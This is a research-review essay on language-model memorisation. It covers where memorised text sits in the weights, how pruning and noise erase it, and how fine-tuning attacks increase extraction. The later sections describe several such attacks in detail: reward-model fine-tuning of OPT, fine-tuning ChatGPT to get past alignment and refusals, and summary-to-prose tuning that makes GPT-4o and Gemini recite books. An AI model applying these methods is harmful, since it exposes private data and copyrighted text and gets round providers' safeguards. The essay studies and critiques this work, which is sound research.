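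The result is weaker evidence for the curvature account than it first appears, because a simpler edit did about as well on the 7B model. That edit deletes the smallest singular components of the matrices without calculating curvature, and it scored 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations. It did clearly worse on quotations in the 1B model. Some of the text also survived the edit. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

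Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation and found that removing individual weights worked better on the Pythia models than removing whole neurons. Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to drop by raising the loss on memorised passages while keeping the loss on other text low. In Pythia 2.8B, it cut the share of test passages the model recited from 53.5% to 9.1% in about 90 seconds, while perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. In the 6.9B model, the share fell from 89.3% to 6.5% and perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. A greedier method cut the share to 1.4% in the larger model, but perplexity rose to 34.6.

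*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a way to find the neurons that leak personal data a company has added by fine-tuning. The method trains one LoRA adapter on the real records and another, as a reference, on copies with the personal details replaced. It then traces the differences between the two models to individual neurons with integrated gradients, which average a neuron's gradient as its activation grows from zero to its actual value. Pruning 1.6% of neurons cut the recall of an extraction attack by a factor of up to 13.9 and, in most of the five models, raised perplexity by no more than 16%. Models pruned with an older method that has no reference model leaked less, but their perplexity rose at least 26-fold. The new method needs the original records with every personal detail marked, so the company can use it but an outside attacker cannot.

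### Where the maps disagree

The methods point to different parts of the model. Stoehr and colleagues used gradients, which singled out one attention head near the bottom of a 12-layer model. That head attends mainly to rare words. Other components stood out when they used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Merullo and colleagues got their best results from feed-forward networks in the upper part of a 32-layer model. Chang and colleagues found that removing neurons across many layers erased a passage far better than removing the same number from one layer. Some of this variation must come from differences between the models and texts, but these results give no general rule about where to look. The lack of a rule also matters for attacks on federated learning that edit only selected layers.

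Successfully deleting memorised text does not prove that a method found the weights that store it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an edit's success does not depend on whether it targets the weights a localisation method identified. Checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it shows only whether they agree. Researchers can instead plant text in known weights and test whether a method finds those weights.

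Two such tests gave very different results. Chang and colleagues trained a small random set of neurons to memorise a new sentence and left everything else frozen. When that set was 0.1% of the neurons, the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest included more than 80% of the set in three of four models. Boglioni and colleagues planted the details of invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion weights, confining each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but did not target the weights that held them with any useful precision. Even a simple gradient method erased the details thoroughly when given the right weights.

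The second test is harder and more realistic. It scatters the data over single weights instead of whole neurons and mixes the planting with ordinary training. It also evaluates methods built to delete text, which can succeed without finding it. The planting left almost no visible trace, which is discouraging for an adversary. A classifier trained to detect the altered weights scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

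Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that memorised text has a separate place in the weights. They planted sequences in Pythia models through further training and concluded that recitation depends on distributed states and on general language ability, so removing memorised text will degrade the model. The losses in arithmetic and factual recall support this conclusion. But BalancedSubnet did little harm to Pythia 2.8B, which suggests that memorisation and general ability overlap only partially.

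Most of these maps also come from text that models recite easily, such as licences and famous speeches, and that text tends to occur many times in training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that rare and frequent sequences interact differently with training updates. A map drawn from famous speeches may therefore be a poor guide to where a model stores a private letter that appeared once.

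### Random damage

An adversary without a map could try disturbing the weights blindly. To first order, a small random change is as likely to help a passage as to hurt it, but curvature tips the balance. If each weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss on passage z is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L_z(\theta + \delta)] \approx L_z(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_z$$

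where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr is the sum of its diagonal. For a memorised passage the loss is already close to its minimum, so this last term is positive, and sharp curvature makes it large. Noise therefore makes recitation less likely on average.

Coarse rounding, which developers use to shrink models, should act in much the same way. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing Δ adds errors with variance Δ²/12, if the errors behave like random noise. The expected rise in loss is then Δ²/24 times the same trace. Storing one fewer bit per weight doubles the spacing and quadruples the rise. This is only a prediction, and it has a known exception, since rounding can restore text that unlearning had removed.

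Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruned attention heads from three models and counted how many known passages each model still recited for 50 tokens. They chose the heads either at random or by searching for ones whose removal did little harm to the model's performance on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Heads removed | Recited before | After guided pruning | After random pruning | Perplexity: original, guided, random |
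|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 4,800 | 1,103 | 910 | 10.1, 9.2, 146.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 4,770 | 4,661 | 7.6, 7.3, 18.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 4,202 | 4,310 | 6.9, 6.7, 17.2 |

Recitation fell by about 80% with either choice of heads, but the choice greatly affected whether the model still worked. The GPT-2 XL results for randomly chosen heads may be unreliable, because the paper gives identical counts for removing 558 and 729 heads, which looks like a copying error. The Pythia results don't have this problem.

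Light random damage has much less effect. When Chang and colleagues removed a random 0.5% of neurons, the models lost only 0.2% to 0.5% of the tokens in memorised passages. Even that could disrupt exact recitation, since it averages 0.1 to 0.24 wrong tokens per 48-token suffix, and up to a quarter of the passages could contain an error.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's measurements help explain why models withstand light damage but fail under heavy damage. In memorised text, the logit of Pythia 2.8B's first-choice token is on average 8.8 higher than that of its second choice, compared with 2.0 in other text. A small disturbance rarely closes a gap that wide. After guided pruning, the gap in memorised text was 3.6. Exact recitation needs every token to be right, so if damage had an independent 2% chance of changing the top choice at each position, only 36% of 50-token passages would survive.

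Changes to the weights can erase memorised text without harming the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted corrupted sequences in the training data of a four-layer model, which then reproduced 13% of them. Five more passes over the clean part of the data reduced this to zero and slightly improved perplexity. The model is tiny and the sequences are artificial, but Ko and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary data also reduced how often it reproduced training text verbatim.

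The evidence suggests that undirected damage usually destroys recitation, but it doesn't show how often damage makes a model recite new passages. The pruning experiments counted only passages that the original model already recited, so the count could only fall. Since different checkpoints of the same model yield different passages, a damaged model may recite a few that the original did not. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro assembled a matched set of passages that their models did not recite, but they used it to study attention and confidence, not to count new recitations. On those passages, the gap between the models' first and second choices shrank slightly after pruning, which gives no sign that hidden text was emerging. An adversary who relied on random damage would lose most of what the model recites, and the gain is unmeasured and probably small.

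### Turning the text up

No published experiment appears to have amplified weights identified as storing memorised text and then counted the passages a model recites. The closest experiment, in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns short answers. The paper studies Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model that had probably seen some benchmark questions in training. The model's scores on those benchmarks rise even after training that rewards wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues traced this effect mainly to feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 20, then multiplied the activations of ten selected neurons in a layer.

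In layer 18, amplification raised accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by 4.4 percentage points and suppression lowered it by 3.8. Neither had a systematic effect on a benchmark that had not leaked. In one case, amplification changed the model's answer from wrong to right. Randomising the three layers in the same region cut accuracy on a set of leaked questions from 98% to 34%.

This is evidence that a directed change can bring out a stored answer that the model otherwise fails to give. It falls short of an attack, because the gain is small and an answer such as "2" is far easier to produce than 50 exact tokens. The method also selects neurons partly by whether they promote the words of the correct answer, and an adversary looking for a secret does not know those words. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier result by Dai and colleagues with similar limits, in which amplifying a few neurons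 made a model more likely to name Dublin as the capital of Ireland.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) found a more general signal. In Pythia 1B, a single neuron separates memorised from unfamiliar tokens with 99% accuracy, and small classifiers called probes do slightly better. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised the loss on memorised text to about the level of unfamiliar text, while the loss on unfamiliar text barely changed. Slonski did not report adding the direction. But in a related test, placing five memorised speeches before an unfamiliar one raised the probe's reading midway through the model from 0.2 to 52 on a scale of 100, and the model's predictions hardly changed. A strong memorisation signal evidently does not supply words that the model never stored. It remains untested whether such a signal would help the model produce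 text that it has stored but narrowly fails to reproduce.

An adversary who adjusts the weights along the gradient of a chosen passage is training the model on text they already have, so they recover nothing. A useful direction in weight space must be derived from other text and also increase extraction of passages the adversary does not have.

Deletion experiments suggest that some directions carry over to passages that were not used to find them. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit suppressed most of the famous quotations, even though they had not used those quotations to choose its settings, whereas BalancedSubnet, trained on specific passages, left 60% of the quotations intact. A natural next experiment would be to enlarge the low-curvature components instead of deleting them, and count newly recited passages alongside a control set of unseen text. It could easily fail, because enlarging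 the components may only distort the output, even if deleting them stops recitation. An adversary could also get a direction by fine-tuning the model on a related task, which does not require knowing where anything is stored.

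## Fine-tuning OPT models on their own output

The text for such fine-tuning can come from the model itself. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests this on OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. The paper assumes an adversary who has the weights but no training data, and who wants as many passages copied from the training data as possible, whatever they contain. After fine-tuning, one of the models produced eight times as many texts with copied passages as before, though these still made up less than 1% of its output.

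### Turning guesses into a reward

The attack starts by sampling 100,000 texts of 256 tokens each from an empty prompt. Roughly one or two in a thousand contain a passage copied from the training data, and the attacker does not know which. To make a guess, Oh and colleagues used perturbation discrepancy, a score that Mitchell, Lee and colleagues introduced in *DetectGPT* (2023) to recognise machine-written text. A second model, q, rewrites small parts of a text x, and the score compares the target model's log probability for x with its average over the rewritten versions x̃:

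$$d(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Text sampled from a model tends to be near a local peak of that model's probability, so rewriting it usually makes it less probable, and d is large and positive. A rewrite of human writing may be more or less probable than the original, so d is close to zero. Oh and colleagues therefore treated a low d as a sign that an output includes human writing, which the model may have copied from its training data. They rewrote each text ten times, replacing about 15% of the words each time.

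Next, they sorted the texts by score and paired each text from the lower half with one from the upper half. In each pair, they labelled the lower-scoring text as more likely to contain training data. Pairing removes the need to choose a cutoff, but the labels are still guesses. They used 40% of the pairs to train a reward model, a small OPT model that learns to predict which text in a pair has the lower score. They used the rest for reinforcement learning, in which the target model generates new texts, the reward model grades them, and each update makes highly graded outputs more likely.

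### How a noisy signal can help

The reward model picked the lower-scoring text in about 62% to 70% of the test pairs, compared with about 50% before training. These figures measure agreement with the guessed labels. Oh and colleagues did not measure how often the reward model picked the text that really contained training data.

The labels themselves are probably poor. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the same score as a membership signal on five kinds of text and five sizes of Pythia model. Its AUC ranged from 51% to 58%, little better than guessing. Suppose the labels are right with probability ½ + a, the reward model agrees with them with probability ½ + b, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reward model is then right about membership with probability

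$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2ab$$

If the labels are right for 55% of pairs and the reward model agrees with them on 65% of pairs, the reward model is right on only 51.5%.

Reinforcement learning can still make use of such a small advantage, because it needs only a difference on average. The usual method penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, with a strength β. Its ideal result multiplies the probability of each text by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Let M be the set of texts that contain copied passages. If their rewards average δ higher than those of other texts, and the noise has the same distribution in both groups, then the odds of producing a text in M become

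$$\frac{P'(M)}{1-P'(M)} = e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{P(M)}{1-P(M)}$$

The noise cancels out. An eightfold rise requires δ to be about 2.1 times β, so a slight preference for copied text is enough if the penalty is weak. If δ is negative, the same training makes copied text rarer.

The correct sign of δ is somewhat uncertain. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, use the same quantity in the opposite direction. They expect a training text to be much more probable than its rewrites, so they take a high d to indicate membership. Koike and colleagues' results also use this direction.

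The two readings can both be right, because they involve different comparisons. Mattern and colleagues compare human-written training texts with other human writing, whereas Oh and colleagues compare a model's outputs with one another, and the model invented nearly all of those. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) gives some support to the second reading. A simple loss test on GPT-Neo 2.7B separated Wikipedia training texts from other human writing with an AUC of 0.66. When the model's own continuations replaced the other human writing, the AUC fell to 0.24, so the test usually rated invented text as more typical of training data than actual training text. But the paper did not test perturbation discrepancy. A passage that a model knows word for word should also become far less probable when a few words are changed, and the reward would then discourage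 the text the attacker wants. Oh and colleagues do not report comparing the scores of outputs with and without copied passages, which could have settled this.

The reward model's training data also contained very few copied passages. At the rates measured for the original models, about 31 of the roughly 32,000 texts in its training pairs would have contained a copied passage for the 1.3B model, and about 62 for the 13B model. It can hardly have learned to recognise memorised text from so few examples. More likely it learned some general trait of low-scoring text, such as a formal style. The one labelled pair printed in the paper fits this explanation. The preferred text is an essay about business leaders and Harvard, the rejected one is an online chat about baking bread, and neither is obviously copied. One pair is weak evidence, but about 70% of the reference data comes from Reddit, and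 a model that shifts away from chat would probably produce more patents, news pages and encyclopedia articles, along with the stock phrases they contain.

### An eightfold rise to less than one per cent

Oh and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from each original model and 100,000 from its fine-tuned version, using the same empty prompt and sampling rules. They counted a text as extracted if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with OPT's training data. They also did a second count in which texts that copied the same training passage counted only once.

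| Model | Before | After | Rise | Before, without repeats | After, without repeats | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 101 (0.10%) | 169 (0.17%) | 1.7× | 56 | 139 | 2.5× |
| 350M | 207 (0.21%) | 325 (0.33%) | 1.6× | 128 | 272 | 2.1× |
| 1.3B | 97 (0.10%) | 775 (0.78%) | 8.0× | 74 | 621 | 8.4× |
| 2.7B | 127 (0.13%) | 517 (0.52%) | 4.1× | 96 | 425 | 4.4× |
| 6.7B | 145 (0.15%) | 545 (0.55%) | 3.8× | 130 | 477 | 3.7× |
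| 13B | 193 (0.19%) | 786 (0.79%) | 4.1× | 165 | 425 | 2.6× |

Fine-tuning raised the 1.3B model's extraction rate about eightfold, from one text in about 1,030 to one in 129, but more than 99% of its output still contained no detected copy. The 1.3B and 13B models ended at almost the same rate, but the relative increase was twice as large for the 1.3B model because it started from half the rate.

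An adversary could also get 775 extracted texts from the original 1.3B model by sampling about 800,000 texts (about 205 million tokens) instead of 100,000. This is practical, since Nasr and colleagues sampled a billion tokens from the same unaltered model. The tampering also takes computation, including generating and scoring a million rewritten texts before the reinforcement learning begins. It is worthwhile if the adversary then samples heavily from the altered model, or if the altered model produces passages that the original almost never would.

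Fine-tuning also led to longer copied passages. In the 1.3B model, the number of texts with a match of at least 192 tokens rose from 1 to 145. Oh and colleagues report a longest match of 1,163 words, but that is impossible in a 256-token output, so the figure is probably in characters.

Their data show no clear trend with model size after tuning. Extraction rose more in the four models with over a billion weights than in the two smaller ones, but among those four it rose most in the 1.3B model, which also leaked the most when repeats were excluded. Before tuning, the 350M model had the highest count, whereas Hayes and colleagues found that larger OPT models leak more when prompted with true prefixes. A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a larger gain. Accuracy was highest for the 350M model (about 70%) and lowest for the 13B model (about 63%), but extraction rose 1.6-fold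 for the 350M model and 4.1-fold for the 13B model.

Some of this irregularity may be due to chance. Oh and colleagues measured each model's extraction only once, arguing that 100,000 samples were enough to reduce bias. A sample that large gives a fairly precise rate for one fine-tuned model, but it cannot show how much the rate would change if they trained that model again. Reinforcement learning is often unstable, and some of their reward models failed to train properly.

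The reference data are also incomplete, because Oh and colleagues could search only ten of the twelve datasets that OPT's developers used. Of the other two, one was no longer available in its original form and one was too large. Their counts are therefore probably too low both before and after tuning. The effect on the ratio is unknown, since tuning may have changed how often the models copy from the missing datasets.

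### New passages, or the same ones more often

The eightfold rise could mean that tuning brought out passages the original model would almost never produce, or that it made the model repeat passages it already produced easily more often. Removing repeats partly tests this. The four larger models still showed gains of 2.6-fold to 8.4-fold, so the extra texts were not all copies of the same few passages. In the 13B model, however, repeats rose from 15% of extracted texts before tuning to 46% after, so much of that model's gain came from repetition.

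Oh and colleagues also compared the texts extracted from the tuned models with those from the originals. For the four larger models, 70% to 98% of the tuned model's texts shared fewer than 64 tokens with any text extracted from the original, and the paper counts these as unique. That cutoff is too generous, because a text counts as extracted if it matches only 50 tokens of training data. A tuned model and its original could both output the same 55-token legal notice, and the tuned model's text would still count as unique. Matches of 50 to 63 tokens made up 44% of the tuned 13B model's extractions.

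The comparison also lacks a control. Two batches from the original model would probably share few extracted texts, because each batch contains only a hundred or two. The original model may still be able to produce texts missing from one batch, as with checkpoints that yield different passages. The clearest test would be to compute the original model's probability for every passage the tuned model produced, but the paper does not report this.

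The figures for the 1.3B model show one clear case of repetition. After tuning, 147 of its 775 extracted texts shared at least 128 tokens with text extracted from the original model. The original had produced only one text with a match that long. Most likely, a single passage went from appearing once in 100,000 texts to appearing nearly 150 times, making up almost a fifth of the tuned model's extractions.

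In another ablation, the share of distinct two-word sequences across all the output rose in every model, from 16% to 27% in the 1.3B model, so the tuned models had not collapsed into repeating themselves. But extracted texts make up less than 1% of the output, so this measure is almost no guide to how varied they are. The four examples of memorised text in the paper are a disclaimer from patents, a newspaper's registration notice, a fair-use statement and a gossip site's appeal for tips. All are stock phrases that websites or patents repeat many times. The evidence that the tuned models sample easy material more often is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that they access new memories is weak.

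### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the whole method on newer models. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* notes that researchers have done little work on how memorisation carries through reinforcement learning. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to parts of the question.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, used reinforcement learning to train models to reconstruct candidate texts, as a method of membership inference. The reward compares the model's attempts with the true continuation and with decoys, so some of the improvement may come from the reward itself rather than memory. They report both the average attempt and the best of 32, which helps separate how often a model reproduces text from whether it can reproduce it at all. For research papers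 in the training data of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the average attempt reproduced 2.4% of the short word sequences in the true text before training and 5.0% after, while the best attempt improved only from 8.1% to 9.5%. Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern on books, but both figures fell slightly for Qwen2 7B on Wikipedia text. These results suggest that the training mostly made good attempts more common and improved the best attempt less.

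*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports the closest test on large recent models. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded three aligned models for correct answers to about a thousand factual questions, none involving personal data. They then asked the models for 200 email addresses from the public Enron archive, excluding any that follow from a person's name by an obvious rule. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, recovered 31 addresses before training and 74 after. Qwen3-8B went from 1 to 10, a larger relative increase but a smaller absolute one.

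The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, but this is a weak control because the addresses contained arbitrary numbers that a guess would almost certainly miss. About 82% of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed without being given a name were genuine, both before and after training, which is better evidence of real recall. Its refusal rate did not change either, so fewer refusals cannot explain its gain. On Qwen3-8B, refusals fell by five percentage points while recall rose by 4.5, so fewer refusals may explain some of that gain. Zhang and Mireshghallah also chose the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, which favours the trained versions. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) also examines fine-tuning's effect on personal data.

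Extraction rose in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment even though their reward contained no membership signal. Perturbation discrepancy may therefore have contributed less to the OPT result than that experiment's design implies. Researchers could test this by repeating the OPT experiment with the labels shuffled at random, and again with them reversed. Oh and colleagues suggest reversed labels as a possible defence but did not test it. If extraction also rose in those runs, reinforcement learning in general, or the change of style it caused, would explain the result better than the guesses about membership.

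## Fine-tuning commercial assistants to recite books and articles

OPT's weights are public, but OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their commercial models private. They do sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example prompts and answers, and the company trains a copy of the model on them for the customer's use. The customer can therefore change the copy's weights without seeing them. Researchers have used these services to make aligned models recite news articles and long passages from novels that the models had learned in their original training. The amount of text they recovered is disputed because the most striking figures count matches of only five words.

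### Returning ChatGPT to plain text completion

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to get past the chat format and trained refusals that make aligned models harder to attack. They trained ChatGPT, through OpenAI's public interface, to continue text as an unaligned model would, then prompted it with random text or the real opening of a document they wanted to extract.

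The strongest version of the attack extracted training text in more than 23% of attempts. In a 2024 blog post on the work, *Extracting (Even More) Training Data From Production Language Models*, Rando and Tramèr report that fine-tuning yielded five times as many training documents as the earlier divergence prompts. Fine-tuning also let them target particular documents, such as *New York Times* articles, which an attacker can't do with divergence prompts.

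Extracting an example from ChatGPT with the divergence prompts cost about two cents. Attacking Google's Gemini cost $113 for 23 examples, or nearly $5 each. Fine-tuning adds a fairly small training fee, which Cooper puts at around $300 for a later experiment on GPT-4o.

The factor of five is more informative than a comparison with ordinary chat, because the divergence prompts had already undone much of the effect of alignment. But it isn't amplification in the strict sense, because the two attacks use different prompts. Much of a diverging model's output is also nonsense, so some of the gain may come from the tuned model writing coherent text more reliably.

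The attack does much worse on some other models. Ko and colleagues got only 2.8% on Llama 3-Instruct 70B and 1.0% on the smaller Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B, in both cases without giving the attacker any training text. They point out that fine-tuning attacks often use a sample of the training data to raise their success rate. The models and the methods of checking also differ, so these figures do not show how much of ChatGPT's 23% depended on such a sample.

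### Expanding summaries into prose

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to extract much longer passages without supplying any of the preceding text. They chose 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o then summarized each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the original order.

Next, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original prose. They used the companies' own services for the first two models and trained a LoRA adapter for DeepSeek, whose weights are open. For 30 of the test books, the fine-tuning data came from other books by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it came only from Haruki Murakami's novels. They always excluded the test book from the fine-tuning data, so any passage of it that the model recited had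 to come from earlier training.

They sampled 100 outputs for each summary and compared every output with the whole test book. Their program marks each word of the book that falls in a run of at least five consecutive matching words. It first removes any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the summary. If C is the set of marked word positions and |B| is the number of words in the book, the score, called book memorisation coverage, is

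$$\text{bmc@5} = \frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.2% for books by the same author and 48.5% for books by other authors. The longest run in a single output exceeded 460 words. Because of the cost, GPT-4o was the only model that Liu and colleagues measured on the full set of books before fine-tuning, but preliminary tests suggested that the other two behaved similarly.

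Training on Murakami worked better for other authors' books than training on an author's own work, probably because of the choice of books. The 51 include bestsellers such as *A Game of Thrones* and *Twilight*, and coverage rises with a book's popularity (a rank correlation of 0.70 with its number of ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers). Murakami is not a special case, since five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave very similar results.

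The results for individual books vary enormously, even within one model. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run after | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
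| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but the model recited over a page of one and never more than a sentence or so of the other. An adversary or a court evidently cannot determine from coverage alone whether a model will recite a book.

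### Five-word matches and chance

Cooper, a co-author of the ChatGPT fine-tuning paper, criticised the coverage figures in 2026. He accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction. He mainly objects that a five-word match is far too short, when the usual minimum is about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

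The scoring method creates many opportunities for chance matches. With a hundred outputs per excerpt, the generated text totals about a hundred times the length of the book, and a phrase that matches once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. The program also splits contractions, so "don't" counts as two words.

Cooper argued that Liu and colleagues needed a negative control to show how much of the coverage was false. The revised version of their paper measures chance overlap in two ways, both using the 30 books from the same-author experiment. Comparing each book directly with three unrelated books gave an average coverage of 0.9%. This underestimates chance overlap, because a single book contains much less text than a hundred outputs per excerpt. The more useful control compared each book with everything the fine-tuned models had written about an unrelated book, and the average was 11.1%.

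This second figure is higher than the untuned GPT-4o's average of about 7.0% for the same 30 books, even though the untuned model had summaries of the right book. Fine-tuning on novels evidently makes a model write more phrases that happen to occur in other novels, so some of the rise in coverage after tuning comes from false matches.

A rough correction is possible if chance matches fall on memorised and other words alike. With true coverage c and a chance rate of 0.111, the measured coverage is

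$$\text{bmc@5} = c + (1-c)\times 0.111$$

Solving for c reduces the average from 48.5% to about 42% for other authors' books, and from 35.2% to about 27% for the same author's books. So coincidence between unrelated texts explains only a modest part of the scores. But the control doesn't account for false matches caused by the summaries.

### Words supplied by the summary

Cooper gives the example of a summary that mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a night walk down to a marsh. A competent writer could easily turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and if the book contains that sentence, the program counts eight matching words. Removing five-word stretches copied from the summary does not exclude this match, because the model has put the sentence together from scattered pieces. Cooper also found that the released code instructs GPT-4o to use every sentence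 of the summary in order. He saw no such instruction for the other two models, which makes comparisons among the three less reliable.

Neither of the two chance measurements tests for this problem. In the 11.1% control, the prompts summarized an unrelated book, so they did not supply the names and events of the book used for scoring. Cooper asked for a control that runs the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training ended, with summaries of that book as prompts.

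In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues compared four measures of how much a summary reveals with the longest verbatim run the model produced, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. On average, a summary contained about 20% of the excerpt's content words and 57% of its proper nouns. All four measures had correlations with run length between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that revealing summaries do not cause the long runs, but Cooper had not claimed that they do. It is weaker evidence about the short runs, since a summary could help a model produce many five-word matches without lengthening its longest run. Also, all the summaries came from the same instructions, and if they reveal similar amounts, the correlations will tend to be small even if every summary helps.

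The long runs often belong to a different part of the book, which is better evidence that they come from memory. In GPT-4o's outputs, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words came from an excerpt other than the one the summary described, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A summary of one scene can hardly supply the wording of another, so the model must already have had that wording. The misplaced passages also tended to resemble the prompted scene. They were 4.4 times as likely as chance to rank among the tenth of the book's excerpts most similar to it. A model therefore seems able to reach memorised text through its subject matter as well as through the exact words that precede it.

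### How much came out in long runs

The revised paper also gives the lengths of the matching runs, which Cooper had found missing. For other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of at least 50. Average coverage was 48.5%, so runs of at least 50 words made up about 2.7% of a book. Runs of at least 20 words made up about 5.7%, so the share at the usual cutoff of 37 words would be between 2.7% and 5.7%. For books by the same author as the fine-tuning data, runs of at least 50 words made up only about 0.6% of a book.

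The typical result is small by this stricter measure, but much harder to dismiss. Before tuning, GPT-4o never produced a run longer than 26 words from the same summaries, so every longer run after tuning is a gain. A few books account for much of the total. Runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* with Gemini. If the 2.7% average weights all 153 book-model combinations equally, the top five contribute about half of it.

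The length figures and chance controls resolve Cooper's complaint that readers could not tell how much of the coverage came from short matches, and partly resolve his complaint about false positives. They also confirm his view that coverage overstates extraction. The revised abstract still leads with the claim that models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, which is true only if one counts five-word matches.

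It is less certain where the models learned the long passages than that their weights contain them. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totaling over eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages from each book. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only 13% had none when the search ignored case and punctuation. Most of the long passages therefore exist on the web in some form. This weakens the inference that the models learned them from complete copies of the books, though 80 of the 81 books are in pirated collections that AI developers may have used.

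### What the attack costs, and who can use it

Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost between $11,500 and $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 to $180 per book. An adversary could spend less by drawing fewer samples, but would still need the book to write the summaries, pick out the genuine passages and put them in order. For most of the 81 books, the recovered text consists mainly of fragments, so Liu and colleagues' suggestion that such output could replace buying the book is implausible. Even for *Coraline*, a paperback contains more of the text and costs less.

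These objections concern the harm to book sales more than the effect of changing the weights. The method works as a test of what a model has stored, even if it is an inefficient way to pirate a novel. It also requires less exact knowledge than supplying a document's actual opening, since someone who remembers what a text was about might be able to summarize it. But Liu and colleagues used very detailed summaries made from the original text, so their results do not show how well a vague description would work.

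Ordinary customers could also extract text by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model to write fiction in a certain style has no reason to check the output against books by unrelated authors. A prompt that summarizes one scene can also lead the model to reproduce text from another.

### Which fine-tuning text works

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the training task itself unlocks memorised text or whether the fine-tuning data also has to resemble what the model learned originally. They repeated the experiment with novels by Virginia Woolf, which are in the public domain, and with machine-written stories, and tested both on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. The results for the machine-written stories, as Cooper reports them, were much lower:

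| Model | Coverage and longest run after synthetic stories | Coverage and longest run after Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4%, 18 words | 72.3%, 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2%, 64 words | 70.8%, 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3%, 90 words | 50.6%, 244 words |

The earlier version of the paper called the synthetic result "near-zero extraction". Cooper objected that a score of 19.4% cannot be treated as almost nothing here if it is treated as a fifth of a book elsewhere. The revised version instead describes marginal gains in coverage and virtually no long runs. That is accurate for GPT-4o, whose longest run was 18 words both before and after tuning. But the other two models produced runs of 64 and 90 words, well above the usual minimum for extraction, so they reproduced some memorised text even after training on invented stories.

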